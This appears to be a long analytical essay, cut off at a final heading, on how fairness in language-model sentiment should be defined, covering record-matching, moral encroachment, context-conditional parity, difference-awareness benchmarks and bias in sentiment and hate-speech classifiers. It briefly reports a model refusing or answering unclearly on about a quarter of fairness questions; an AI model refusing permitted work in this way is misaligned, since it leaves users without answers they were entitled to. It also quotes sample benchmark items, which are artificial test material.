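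A model can come close to the record and still not meet the standard. If each group's distribution lies within 0.03 of its reference, the gap between the groups can still be 0.06 wider than in the reference, because the two errors may be in opposite directions. Even a model that has learned the record perfectly can widen a gap if the user lowers the temperature. Suppose the tone of a text depends on one choice between a positive and a negative word, and the positive word has a probability of 60% for one group and 50% for another. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The 60% becomes 69% and the 50% doesn't change, so the gap grows from 10 points to 19.

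### Nine models and a Wikipedia baseline

For *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, researchers at M42 in Abu Dhabi trained nine small models from scratch, pairing each of three designs (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) with each of three bodies of text, one medical and two from the general web, each of 89 billion tokens. They then cut off BOLD's Wikipedia sentences, each of which names a person, soon after the name. The models completed the sentences, and a classifier labelled both the completions and the originals as positive, neutral or negative.

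Sentiment differed between groups in the Wikipedia sentences themselves. Sentences about men were negative more often (4.4%) than sentences about women (2.9%). Hispanic and Latino Americans had the largest share of negative sentences (12.6%), Asian Americans the largest share of positive ones (44.3%), and European Americans the largest share of neutral ones (60.4%).

The models only partly reproduced this pattern. Most of them wrote negative text about Hispanic and Latino Americans less often than Wikipedia did. Models trained on FineWeb, one of the web datasets, tended to be more positive about every ethnic group. The general-web models mostly kept or increased the high share of positive text about Asian Americans. The medical models made text about European Americans even more neutral, but showed no statistically significant shift from Wikipedia in text about men and women.

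The researchers describe a tendency to amplify existing patterns and, where the baseline was very negative, to correct them. But they tested how far each group had moved from its own baseline, not whether the gaps between groups had grown. If a model becomes more positive about every group by the same amount, every group moves from its baseline but no gap widens. In their results, the gap in negative text appears to have shrunk for Hispanic and Latino Americans, and some gaps in positive text may have grown.

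The baseline these models were supposed to match is also doubtful. For ethnicity, it consists of sentences about notable people, such as actors, musicians and entrepreneurs, so the figure of 12.6% describes how Wikipedia covers some famous Hispanic and Latino Americans, not what the group is like. The researchers suggest that the medical models' neutral output may reflect a more balanced portrayal in medical text, but the dry style of journal articles would explain it just as well.

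A neutral tone also did not guarantee even treatment. In a separate test, the researchers measured how likely each model was to name particular painkillers after a description of a patient in pain. The medical Llama model gave all nine opioids a higher probability for patients described as American Indian or Alaska Native than for patients whose ethnicity was not mentioned. The same was true for Middle Eastern or North African patients, but for white patients only four of the nine became more likely. All nine models had fewer than 180 million parameters (adjustable numbers set during training), and the researchers expect that larger models might be less sensitive to such words.

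### From facts to tone

Critics of record-matching point out that a fact has no single correct tone. A casualty figure can appear in a bitter paragraph about a government or an admiring one about rescue workers, and both can be accurate. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, the philosopher Georgi Gardiner gives an example of a fact that may seem unflattering, that the members of some community leave smaller tips than average. A writer could call them stingy, but the same figure also fits a text that implies nothing bad about anyone, because tipping follows local convention and people with less money have less to spare for it.

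Gardiner makes a related point about a woman who sees four young men in a Baltimore alley, apparently selling drugs. She may believe that dealers are selfish and violent, or that poverty pushes young people into the trade. Whether her belief that the men are selling drugs is morally objectionable depends on these other beliefs, even though she saw the same thing in either case.

A supporter of record-matching can reply that facts still rule out some tones, since no accurate account of a massacre is cheerful. This is a good reply, but it makes the target a range. If the facts about a country are compatible with any average sentiment from 0.2 to 0.5, a developer cannot use them to choose a value within that range. A second country with different facts may have an overlapping range, in which case the facts would permit a gap in sentiment between the two countries without requiring one.

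The training text and Wikipedia supply definite sentiment distributions, but how often they mention a group negatively is not a fact about the people in it. If a militia of 200 carries out a series of attacks in a country of ten million people, and 700 of 1,000 news articles about the country cover the attacks, most of the coverage will be negative even though only 0.002% of the population took part. A model that reproduces this share describes the news coverage correctly, but a reader who takes it as a description of the country's people will be badly wrong.

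Gardiner describes a similar mistake with crime statistics. Very few people commit robbery, so even if the rate is higher in one racial group than in another, that is almost no evidence about any particular member. She also reports an argument by the philosopher Jessie Munton that people can believe a true statistic but misunderstand what it covers. They may, for example, attribute a difference in crime rates to a group's nature when it results from poverty and oppression. For text, the remedy would be to include the explanation with the figure, but a target for sentiment scores does nothing to encourage this.

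### True generalisations about individuals

Some philosophers think that applying a generalisation to a particular person can wrong that person, even if the generalisation is true and the text explains it fairly. Rima Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, imagines a waiter called Spencer who has read studies showing that Black diners tip less on average than white diners. He bears nobody ill will, but when a Black diner sits in his section, he believes that this diner will tip badly. Basu grants that the belief may fit the evidence and even be true, but holds that Spencer still wrongs the diner.

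Basu argues that Spencer can wrong the diner by what he believes, even if he gives her no worse service. In her example, a security guard believes that a customer has stolen the purse she is carrying, but he lets her pass because he hates his employer. He would also have let her pass if he had thought her honest, and she will never find out what he believed. Basu holds that he still wrongs her, because people care about what others believe of them and can be wronged without knowing it, as when a partner hides an affair. This argument depends on intuition, and Basu asks her readers at the outset to grant that Spencer seems to do wrong.

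Ma and Valton (2023) disagree with each other about this intuition in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, where they consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man with two armed robberies and an attempted one. One of them thinks the score itself wronged Borden, but the other does not find this intuitive if nobody learned of the score or acted on it.

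If Spencer's belief is wrong although the evidence supports it, morality seems to forbid what rationality requires. Moral encroachment is an attempt to remove this conflict. It begins with evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if it fits the evidence. In terms of probability, evidence *E* justifies believing a claim *c* only if

$$P(c \mid E) \ge t$$

where *t* is a threshold. The formula doesn't say how high the threshold should be. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu describes two people at a restaurant whose waiter is "pretty sure" that no dish contains nuts. That is good enough for the diner who merely dislikes nuts, but not for the one with a deadly allergy. Their evidence is the same, so what differs must be how much evidence each of them needs. Philosophers call this pragmatic encroachment, because practical stakes affect what a person may justifiably believe.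 Moral encroachment is the view, as Basu (2021) defines it in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, that moral considerations bear on justification too.

Basu illustrates it with a social club where 5 of the 500 guests and all 50 staff are Black. A member sees a well-dressed Black man and concludes that he works there, which has a probability of 50/55, or 91%. Basu argues that this belief is unjustified, even though a 90% chance of rain would justify believing that it will rain, because the moral stakes raise the threshold for justification. The club's numbers result from excluding Black people, and the member relies on them without the care warranted by this history. She writes that facts "may not be racist, but they may be products of racism". The same applies to written records, which can accurately describe conditions that injustice created.

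A higher threshold does not capture all of Basu's view. She thinks the member would do wrong even if the man did work there, and that people would resist the inference however high the percentage. She also thinks moral stakes can lower the threshold, for instance when a woman reports a sexual assault, and doubts that any general principle determines whether it should go up or down. A developer would have trouble turning this view into a rule for a model.

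Critics hold that morality has no bearing on whether evidence is sufficient. Osborne's *What do we epistemically owe to each other?* describes the orthodox views, on which people owe each other either nothing where belief is concerned or only responsible believing. Gardiner argues that ordinary standards of evidence already explain what went wrong when a woman at the historian John Hope Franklin's Washington club handed him her coat check. She relied on his race and ignored better evidence, since Franklin was about eighty and hosting a party, and all the attendants wore uniforms.

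Gardiner holds that "tracking the truth accurately cannot be morally wrong". She also finds the consequences of moral encroachment odd. Under it, Spencer might be allowed to believe that white diners will tip above average, but not that any diner will tip below it. And she warns that avoiding unwelcome statistics can hide injustice, because people need to acknowledge that being Black makes a particular person more likely to end up in prison.

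Fabre (2022), in *Doxastic Wrongs, Non-Spurious Generalizations and Particularized Beliefs*, notes that most of the cases philosophers discuss involve false beliefs. Cases involving true beliefs matter more for record-matching, and Gardiner's position supports record-matching in those cases. A model should be able to report an accurate average about tipping or imprisonment.

But her position does not support matching the record one person at a time. Suppose a model writes about a Black man in the club's lobby, and 91% of its texts call him a member of staff. That matches the club's figures exactly, but each of those texts states as fact something the figures make only probable. Gardiner counts an outright belief of this kind as a mistake about evidence. Basu, on the other side of the debate, agrees and also counts it as a wrong to the man. If the man is fictional, nobody is wronged, but readers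 may still pick up the stereotype.

If the person described is real, it matters how the text will be used. Ma and Valton suggest that AI systems should need more evidence when more is at stake. A 75% probability of cancer would call for more tests than a 75% probability of flu, and a system that decides treatment on its own would need to meet a stricter standard than one that only advises a doctor. By the same reasoning, a model writing a job reference for a real person should rely on what that person has done and give little or no weight to their group's average.

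## The case for equal sentiment only in equal contexts

A job reference may fairly be warmer for one applicant than for another because the first did better work, but not because the second is Moroccan. Likewise, under the context-conditional target, a gap between two groups' sentiment distributions is acceptable if it arises because the texts about them describe different circumstances, but not if it remains when the circumstances are alike.

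To state the target exactly, let *S* be the sentiment score of a randomly drawn text, *G* the group it is about and *C* its context, meaning whichever features somebody has decided are relevant, such as whether the text concerns a war. The target is

$$P(S \le s \mid G=a,\, C=c) = P(S \le s \mid G=b,\, C=c)$$

for every score *s*, every pair of groups *a* and *b*, and every context *c* that occurs with both. If a model meets this condition, anyone who knows a text's context learns nothing more about its likely sentiment from the name of the group.

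The condition comes from research on automated decisions. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a version for courts, under which judges would detain equal shares of Black and white defendants who have the same number of prior convictions. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, extend it from yes-or-no decisions to whole distributions of scores. They measure the Wasserstein distance between the groups in each context and then combine the results. The simplest combination is a weighted average,

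$$\sum_c w(c)\, W_1(P_{a,c},\, P_{b,c})$$

where the weights *w*(*c*) add up to 1.

The target does not apply to contexts that occur with only one group. If only one country on a list has had a famine, a model may write about that famine in any tone. Testing also requires several texts per group in every context, so *C* cannot be very detailed. If 10% of 1,000 texts about a country concern conflict, an auditor has only 100 such texts, and dividing them further soon makes the samples so small that much of the measured distance is due to chance.

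### Separating subject from tone

Suppose a model writes about two countries, A and B, and every text concerns either conflict or daily life:

| Subject | Share of A's texts | A's mean score | Share of B's texts | B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 60% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.35 |
| Daily life | 40% | 0.60 | 90% | 0.65 |
| All texts | 100% | 0.42 | 100% | 0.62 |

A's overall mean is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.42. B's is 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.62, so the gap is 0.20. If the model kept the same tone toward A on each subject but wrote about A with B's mix of subjects, A's mean would be 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.57. The difference in subjects therefore accounts for 0.57 − 0.42 = 0.15 of the gap. The remaining 0.62 − 0.57 = 0.05 comes from tone, because the model writes slightly more negatively about A on either subject.

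The context-conditional target removes only this 0.05. If the model gave both countries the midpoint of their two means in each subject, 0.325 for conflict and 0.625 for daily life, the overall means would be 0.445 and 0.595. The remaining gap of 0.15 would come entirely from A's having more texts about conflict.

To close the whole gap without changing the subjects, A's texts would have to score 0.20 higher. Its conflict texts would then score 0.50, while B's would stay at 0.35. The model would write more cheerfully about A's wars than about B's only because A has more of them. Ghassemi and colleagues give a lending example with the same structure. A bank approves 50% of men and 50% of women, but at every income level its approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for men. The overall rates match only because more of the women have high incomes.

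The split between subject and tone is unambiguous here because B's texts score 0.05 higher in both subjects. If B's conflict texts averaged 0.45 instead, the total gap would be 0.21, and tone would account for 0.06 of it using B's mix of subjects but 0.11 using A's mix, which gives conflict more weight. An auditor has to choose one of these mixes or something in between, and Ghassemi and colleagues likewise leave the weights in their average open. The split also covers only means, while the target requires the whole distributions to match within each context.

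Research on causal fairness arrives at the same split. The name of a country can affect the sentiment of a text directly, or indirectly by changing the subject. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person's group been different along the unfair paths only. Their formulas for the two effects, with B as the baseline, are

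$$\text{direct} = E[S_A(C_B)] - E[S_B], \qquad \text{indirect} = E[S_A] - E[S_A(C_B)]$$

where $S_A(C_B)$ is the sentiment of texts with A's tone and B's subjects. In the example the direct effect is 0.57 − 0.62 = −0.05 and the indirect effect is 0.42 − 0.57 = −0.15. These figures are causal effects only if nothing else influences both subject and sentiment. If some prompts resembled news reports, for instance, they might produce both more conflict and gloomier wording, and the calculation would have to hold the style of the prompt fixed.

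Kusner and colleagues' main definition of counterfactual fairness counts every effect of group membership, but they also offer a variant that exempts causal paths someone judges to be fair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes the intuition behind this approach as the view that a sensitive attribute may legitimately influence a decision along certain paths. People have to decide which paths are legitimate, because the mathematics only measures the effect along each one.

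### Swaps that change the right answer

The same issue arises when classifiers score single sentences for toxicity. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) found that one classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They wanted such pairs to receive the same score, but not all pairs. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that scores them equally either misses an insult or flags a harmless remark. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, and argue that fairness requires equal scores only when swapping the group term doesn't change the right answer.

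They had no general way to recognise these pairs, so they relied on the rule of thumb that asymmetric pairs are rarer among harmless comments, and in one version of their method they penalised unequal scores only on those comments. The average score difference between swapped versions fell from 0.140 to 0.012 on harmless comments, but it also fell from 0.241 to 0.029 on toxic comments, where the penalty never applied. Training had pushed the classifier's internal representations of the group words together, so it had largely lost the ability to tell them apart in any context. This is a practical problem for the context-conditional target, because training a model to treat groups equally in some contexts may make it do so in all of them.

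Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, tried to identify automatically which swaps of group names should leave a classifier's score unchanged. A post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries is still hateful if it says "Hispanics" instead, but makes little sense with "women". They had GPT-2 estimate how likely each sentence was, and penalized unequal scores only when the swapped sentence was at least as likely as the original. On posts from the social network Gab, this more than halved the average score difference between swapped versions of simple, non-stereotyped sentences, and the classifier detected hate speech as well as before. Applying the penalty to every swap in non-hateful posts, as an earlier method did, made detection worse and left the score difference almost unchanged.

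The selection works because GPT-2 has learned stereotypes. It assigns a higher probability to a sentence about terrorism with "Muslim" than with most other group words, which helps a classifier recognise whom a hateful post is aimed at. The method would be circular if it were used to test which contexts are interchangeable in text that the model itself writes. A model that strongly associated Muslims with terrorism would assign the swapped sentences a low probability, so the method would not require it to treat them equally.

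Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues name sentiment analysis as a task in which group words play no special role, but Garg and colleagues expect asymmetric counterfactuals there too. Garg and colleagues are right, since "That's so gay" is negative in sentiment as well as toxic, and "That's so straight" usually is not. They also expect these cases to be harder to separate out for sentiment, because sentiment labels don't divide them as neatly as "toxic" and "non-toxic" do.

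### Testing for difference awareness

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) argues that most fairness tests for language models count any difference in treatment as bias, even though some differences are correct. Garg and colleagues wanted to avoid the same mistake. The US military draft, for example, applies only to men, and an American shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Google's image generator ignored such differences in 2024 when it drew racially diverse Nazis. The paper uses the term difference awareness for a model's ability to recognise when facts or values warrant treating groups differently.

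They sort tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests have factual answers, such as which religious groups face persecution in a given country. Normative tests depend on values that the test's designers should state, such as who should get a loan. Correlation tests measure associations, for example by comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". These prompts don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

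Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks published before August 2024. In 32 of them, a model that ignored all group differences could get a perfect score. More than half were correlation tests, and only three both specified their aim fully and required a model to distinguish between groups. The researchers acknowledge that the sorting involved some judgement. They quote BOLD, the dataset of Wikipedia openings, as an example of treating every disparity as bias, but they list it among the difference-aware benchmarks.

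They class the 2019 sentiment study by Huang and colleagues as a correlation test that assumes equal treatment, and its prompt "My friend is a baker, and we" fits that description well. They consider such tests useful for finding problems to investigate but too underspecified to measure difference awareness, and they wrote none for their own benchmark. If they are right, the distance of 0.13 between bakers and accountants can't be judged good or bad until someone states what the texts are for. For open-ended tasks, they suggest giving users the choice, as Google Translate does when it offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender.

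The benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets, four descriptive and four normative. In half of the questions in each set the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. For example:

| Set | Kind | The groups differ | The groups are alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | Descriptive | Could Catholics or Protestants from Mexico better argue for US asylum in 2014? | The same question about Christians and Buddhists from Cambodia |
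| Affirmative action | Normative | Should there be more effort to recruit Black or white Americans as management analysts? | The same question about ticket agents |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Should a Lakota or a white American avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party? | The same question about a tiara |

The other sets cover the religious make-up of countries, the make-up of occupations, US discrimination law, harmful assumptions and offensive phrases.

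Wang and colleagues use two metrics. Among the 1,000 questions in a set where the groups differ, let *A* be the number the model answers correctly, *B* the number where it picks the wrong group, and *C* the number where it says that the groups are alike. Among the 1,000 where the groups are alike, let *D* and *E* be the numbers where it wrongly picks the first or the second group. Then

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

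DiffAware measures how often a model picks the right group when there is a difference that matters. CtxtAware falls when the model also distinguishes between groups where no such difference exists. On a test with 1,000 cases of each kind, a model that picks the right group in 600 of the first kind and wrongly distinguishes the groups in 200 of the second scores 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.75 on CtxtAware. A model that always chooses a group, and chooses correctly whenever there is a difference, scores 1 and 0.5. Random guessing scores a third on both.

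Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new metrics, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware, but DiffAware scores did not correlate with capability.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models instructions meant to reduce bias, such as a request to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. Some answers to factual questions also got worse. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised DiffAware but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also began to distinguish groups that they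 should have treated alike.

This is good evidence that a general instruction to treat groups equally can make a model less accurate. It is weaker evidence about tone, because a model can choose the right option in a quiz and still write contemptuously about the group it chose. Several of the normative answers are also disputable, especially those on affirmative action. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to pick the sets whose values they share.

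### A shortcut, or a missing ability?

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offered another explanation for the low scores. They suspect that models can often recognise relevant differences but struggle to decide in a single step both whether a difference matters and what follows from it, so the models fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same.

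Their remedy, Distinguish-Decide, uses a prompt that describes two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one that gives everyone equal basic liberties and one that permits inequalities if they most benefit the worst off. The model first answers with one word, "liberty" if group membership is irrelevant to the question or "difference" if it is relevant. It then answers the question.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with ten models on the four normative sets. Of the five methods they compared, theirs had the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even though one rival method gave the model worked examples from the same set. On affirmative action, the DiffAware of GLM-5.1, a large Chinese model, rose from 11.8% to 79.1%. They also searched seven smaller models for neurons associated with each principle. In six of the seven, the neurons associated with equal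 treatment were more active in over 70% of the scenarios under ordinary prompting, which fits the idea that models treat groups equally by default.

But DiffAware covers only half of the questions, and results on the other half, where the groups are alike, were often poor. With the two-step method, GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware on affirmative action rose from 76.8% to 89.7%, but its accuracy on all the questions fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. Because the two halves are equal in size, its accuracy on the other half must have fallen from 44% to about 14%. GLM-5.1, by contrast, improved overall, from 55% to 71%. The two-step method ranked close to last of the five methods on average for CtxtAware on affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

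Zhang and colleagues also found that the shortcut tends to move into the first step, where the correct answer is "difference" half the time. GPT-5.6 Luna chose "difference" for 96.7% of the affirmative-action questions and 10.6% of those on cultural appropriation. A correct first step also does not guarantee a better final answer. When the researchers inserted the correct labels, results improved on these two sets but hardly changed on the other two. On offensive phrases, Qwen3-8B scored higher on DiffAware with the wrong labels (11.2%) than with the right ones (4.9%).

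Changing the prompt can therefore bring out many correct distinctions, but for some models it mostly replaced one default with another. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, had found a similar imbalance when they asked Llama 3 8B only whether answering a question required recognising group differences. Its answer was yes for 88.6% of the prompts, when the right share was 50.2%. It was correct on 11.3% of the questions where the groups were alike, partly because about a quarter of its outputs were refusals or unclear.

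Pan and colleagues then trained the model on explanations written by a stronger model. Its judgements became more accurate, but some of its explanations became more harmful. Asked whether a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when it hires a director of religious education, the original model wrongly answered no, with a harmless remark about qualifications. The trained model correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. Further training on safer explanations reduced such cases by 72.6%, and overall accuracy ended at 68.8%, up from 39.0%. The diocese example shows why a model that is allowed to distinguish between groups also needs a separate limit on tone. The context-conditional target limits tone only relative to texts about other groups in the same context.

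### Who chooses the context

Everything in the target depends on *C*. In the example of countries A and B, suppose someone divides the conflict texts into those about attacks, which average 0.25 for both countries, and those about peace talks, which average 0.45. Attacks make up three quarters of A's conflict texts and half of B's. Daily life divides into hardship, at 0.50 for both countries, and leisure, at 0.70. Hardship makes up half of A's daily-life texts and a quarter of B's. These figures reproduce all the means in the earlier table, but the verdict on the model changes with the choice of *C*:

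| What counts as context | Part of the gap in means that the target removes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Conflict or daily life | 0.05 |
| Attacks, peace talks, hardship or leisure | 0 |

A developer who wanted to pass an audit could try different definitions of *C* until the gap disappeared. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, warns that conditional parity lets decision makers game the system, and recommends asking domain experts or legal officers which features to allow. Fixing *C* before measuring anything and applying it to every group would also help.

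An auditor acting in good faith can still control for the wrong features. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) explain that an auditor who controls for too little may mistake a justified difference for discrimination, while one who controls for irrelevant features may hide real discrimination. To avoid both errors in a study of 2.2 million police stops in New York, they used all the available data to estimate how useful each possible decision would be, then compared people with the same estimates. This method requires an outcome that makes a decision useful. A sentence about a friend from Syria has no such outcome, so an auditor has no comparable way to tell which of its features are relevant.

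In lending, an applicant's income is a fact about the applicant, but a language model often determines the subject of the text it generates. If a user types "My friend is from A, and we" and the model brings up war 60% of the time, comparing sentiment only between outputs on the same subject leaves out what may be the worst part of the model's behaviour. The same applies to hardship in the table above, since a model that keeps describing people from A as poor may be repeating a stereotype. How much of the gap in real models comes from subject matter is an empirical question, but even a gap due entirely to subject matter could be unfair.

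A supporter of the target can answer by counting as context only what the user has supplied or what the question requires. A request for an account of A's civil war then permits grim text, but the sentence about a friend does not. If *C* includes only the wording of an open prompt, the target is equivalent to the equal-distribution target, so supporters of parity have in effect chosen a *C* too. Limiting context to what the user supplies or the question requires seems the most defensible version of the target, but it leaves hard cases. For example, someone who asks for a short introduction to A has not mentioned war, but a good introduction would mention a recent one.

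The right features may also depend on the kind of group. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) criticises researchers for measuring racism, sexism, ageism and discrimination against disabled people in the same way, although these work differently. War and peace are plausible contexts for countries but of little use for occupations, where the dangers of the work might matter more. A developer would therefore need to justify several definitions of *C*.

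Past injustice can affect the context. Suppose police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct. Judges who then treat defendants with equal numbers of convictions alike will carry the unfairness of the arrests into their decisions. The earlier example of women applying to departments that admit few applicants raises a similar doubt. The same pattern appeared in graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, and Chiappa and Gillam do not regard it as unfair. The original study found that the admissions committees did not discriminate against women overall, but suggested that screening earlier in the educational system had shaped the applications.

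Chiappa and Gillam's method for automated decisions can handle some of these cases by correcting the affected feature. If part of a test score resulted from unfair treatment of a group, the method removes that part and keeps the remaining information about the applicant. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposes a conditional measure as the minimum statistical evidence in European discrimination cases, but stresses that judges have to interpret equality in light of local circumstances.

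Neither approach is easy to apply to a text about a war. Suppose country A is at war because a richer neighbour invaded it. If conflict counts as context, the invasion also leads to gloomier text about A's people. If it does not, the model must either avoid the subject or write about A's war more cheerfully than about anyone else's. A supporter of the context-conditional target can reasonably accept the gloomier text, since any honest account of an invasion is grim, and still insist that the model write no more coldly about A's dead than about the neighbour's.

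## The case for preventing harms instead of setting a distribution

A rule that a model should write no more coldly about one country's dead than about another's still requires comparing tone. Supporters of the fourth position think tone is the wrong thing to compare, because a sentiment score doesn't itself help or harm anyone. A text that calls a religious minority vermin, or denies that anyone ever persecuted it, does harm whatever the average sentiment scores are. Developers should therefore work out which harms their models can do, prevent those, and judge any remaining differences in tone by what people use the text for.

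Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) provided much of the basis for this view in *Language (Technology) is Power*. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 32% gave no apparent ethical reason for their concern, while many others never explained who was harmed or how. They note that researchers treat some findings as self-evident bias, such as a system giving different sentiment scores to sentences with African American and European American names. They ask researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, and warn against measuring whatever is convenient. That warning applies to sentiment, which is convenient to measure.

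Blodgett and colleagues use a common distinction between allocational harms, where a system distributes loans, jobs or other goods unfairly, and representational harms, where it demeans groups, portrays them less favourably or fails to recognise that they exist. Researchers often justify work on representational harms by pointing to allocational ones. Thirty of the papers mentioned allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Blodgett and colleagues hold that representational harms matter in their own right, because language helps keep some groups above others. On their view, a demeaning text is objectionable even if nobody can show that it later led to someone losing a job.

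### What makes a text harmful

Preventing harm requires a definition of it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people do things by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and one of its effects is that someone passes the salt. Similarly, a model's output can be an act of stereotyping, demeaning or erasing. The harm is the effect of that act, which is to entrench a social hierarchy that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others.

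| Act | What the text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Treats a group's members as alike and unlike others, and a trait as the mark of a real member | Every member of a group has the same talent |
| Demeaning | Takes power from a group by setting it apart, without making the trait a test of membership | A group is diseased, childish or dangerous |
| Erasing | Ignores differences that matter within a hierarchy | A group does not exist, or its persecution was not so bad |

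These definitions can conflict with the equal-distribution target. Corvi and colleagues count downplaying a group's suffering as erasure, and a model that had to write as cheerfully about a persecuted minority as about everyone else might do that. Some gaps are also unimportant under these definitions. Few people would say that bakers and accountants stand in a harmful hierarchy, so the distance of 0.13 between them may not harm anyone.

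The drawback is that someone has to decide which hierarchies are harmful. Corvi and colleagues name race, gender, religion, disability and several others, but their list does not settle whether a harsh text about a church's doctrine demeans its members. Someone auditing for parity does not have to decide this. A sceptic might also object that Corvi and colleagues assume what they should prove, because they count a hierarchy as entrenched as soon as a model produces a demeaning text, before any reader has changed their mind. They do separate this from later effects, such as people withdrawing from public debate, which researchers can discover only by studying people.

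### Tone and attitude

A sentiment score is a poor detector of these acts because tone and attitude can differ, as in a grim but respectful obituary. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "regard" for the attitude a text expresses towards a group. In one of its examples, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", sentiment is negative and regard is positive. In another, XYZ is a pimp whose friend is happy, and sentiment is positive while regard is negative.

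"The Woman Worked as a Babysitter" compares sentiment with regard in 360 samples of text written by language models. Three people rated each sample for both, with the group replaced by "XYZ". In text that continued openings such as "XYZ was known for", the rank correlation between sentiment and regard was 0.95. In text about jobs it was 0.70, because people describe jobs in neutral words even when the jobs carry prestige or stigma. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. So sentiment is a good proxy for regard in some contexts, but a model could have equal sentiment for two groups while giving one of them all the disreputable jobs.

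The problem persists in newer models. *From Minds to Models* (2026) found weak evidence that the sentiment of ChatGPT's answers differs across racial groups. It warns that a lower average score for one group does not show a less favourable attitude, because the score also depends on the subject matter, and it recommends holding the topic constant. The context-conditional target already does this, so the warning applies mainly to comparisons of raw sentiment.

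Regard can be measured directly, but the methods are still crude. Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier on 212 labelled examples, and it labelled nearly 80% of a 30-example test set correctly. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* still uses a version of this classifier in 2026, and only for gender and race, leaving out nationality, religion and occupation.

### Classifiers that react to names

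A sentiment score can be unfair to some groups even as a measure of tone. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 systems entered in a competition on emotion in tweets. They wrote 8,640 short sentences, such as "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking", and varied only the person mentioned. Of the 36 systems that predicted sentiment, 29 rated sentences with European American names consistently higher than the same sentences with African American names, and four did the opposite. For gender, 22 rated sentences about women consistently higher than the same sentences about men, and nine did the opposite. The average differences were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scores for a single pair of sentences could differ by as much as 0.34.

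Even an average error of 0.03 matters when the goal is a gap of zero. Suppose a classifier scores any text 0.03 lower if it contains a name from group A. A model can then reach a measured gap of zero only by writing about A more positively than about B. An error of this size could create or hide a gap as small as the 0.015 between GPT-4o mini's texts about women and men in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*.

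Language models now do much of this rating, and they have a similar weakness. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups, by asking whether the result was hate speech. All four models had an overall balanced accuracy above 95%. But Hy4 Preview's miss rate for hateful sentences was 8.3 percentage points higher when they were about women than when the same sentences were about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. The gaps for the other two models were much smaller. In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, its explanation described the sentence as personal dislike or an attack on an individual, although it classified the sentence as an attack on a group when the target changed.

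*Rating the Raters* (2026) likewise found that a model's threshold for calling a comment hateful depends on whom the comment targets. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a statistically significant shift. Most models had a lower threshold for comments about Jews.

This evidence weakens the case for equal sentiment, but it also complicates the case for preventing harms, because a developer has to detect hateful text to prevent it. A written definition of hateful text may not help. When Wang and Song added one that listed sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women remained, and one model missed more hateful sentences about immigrants, whom the definition did not mention.

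### Praise that stereotypes

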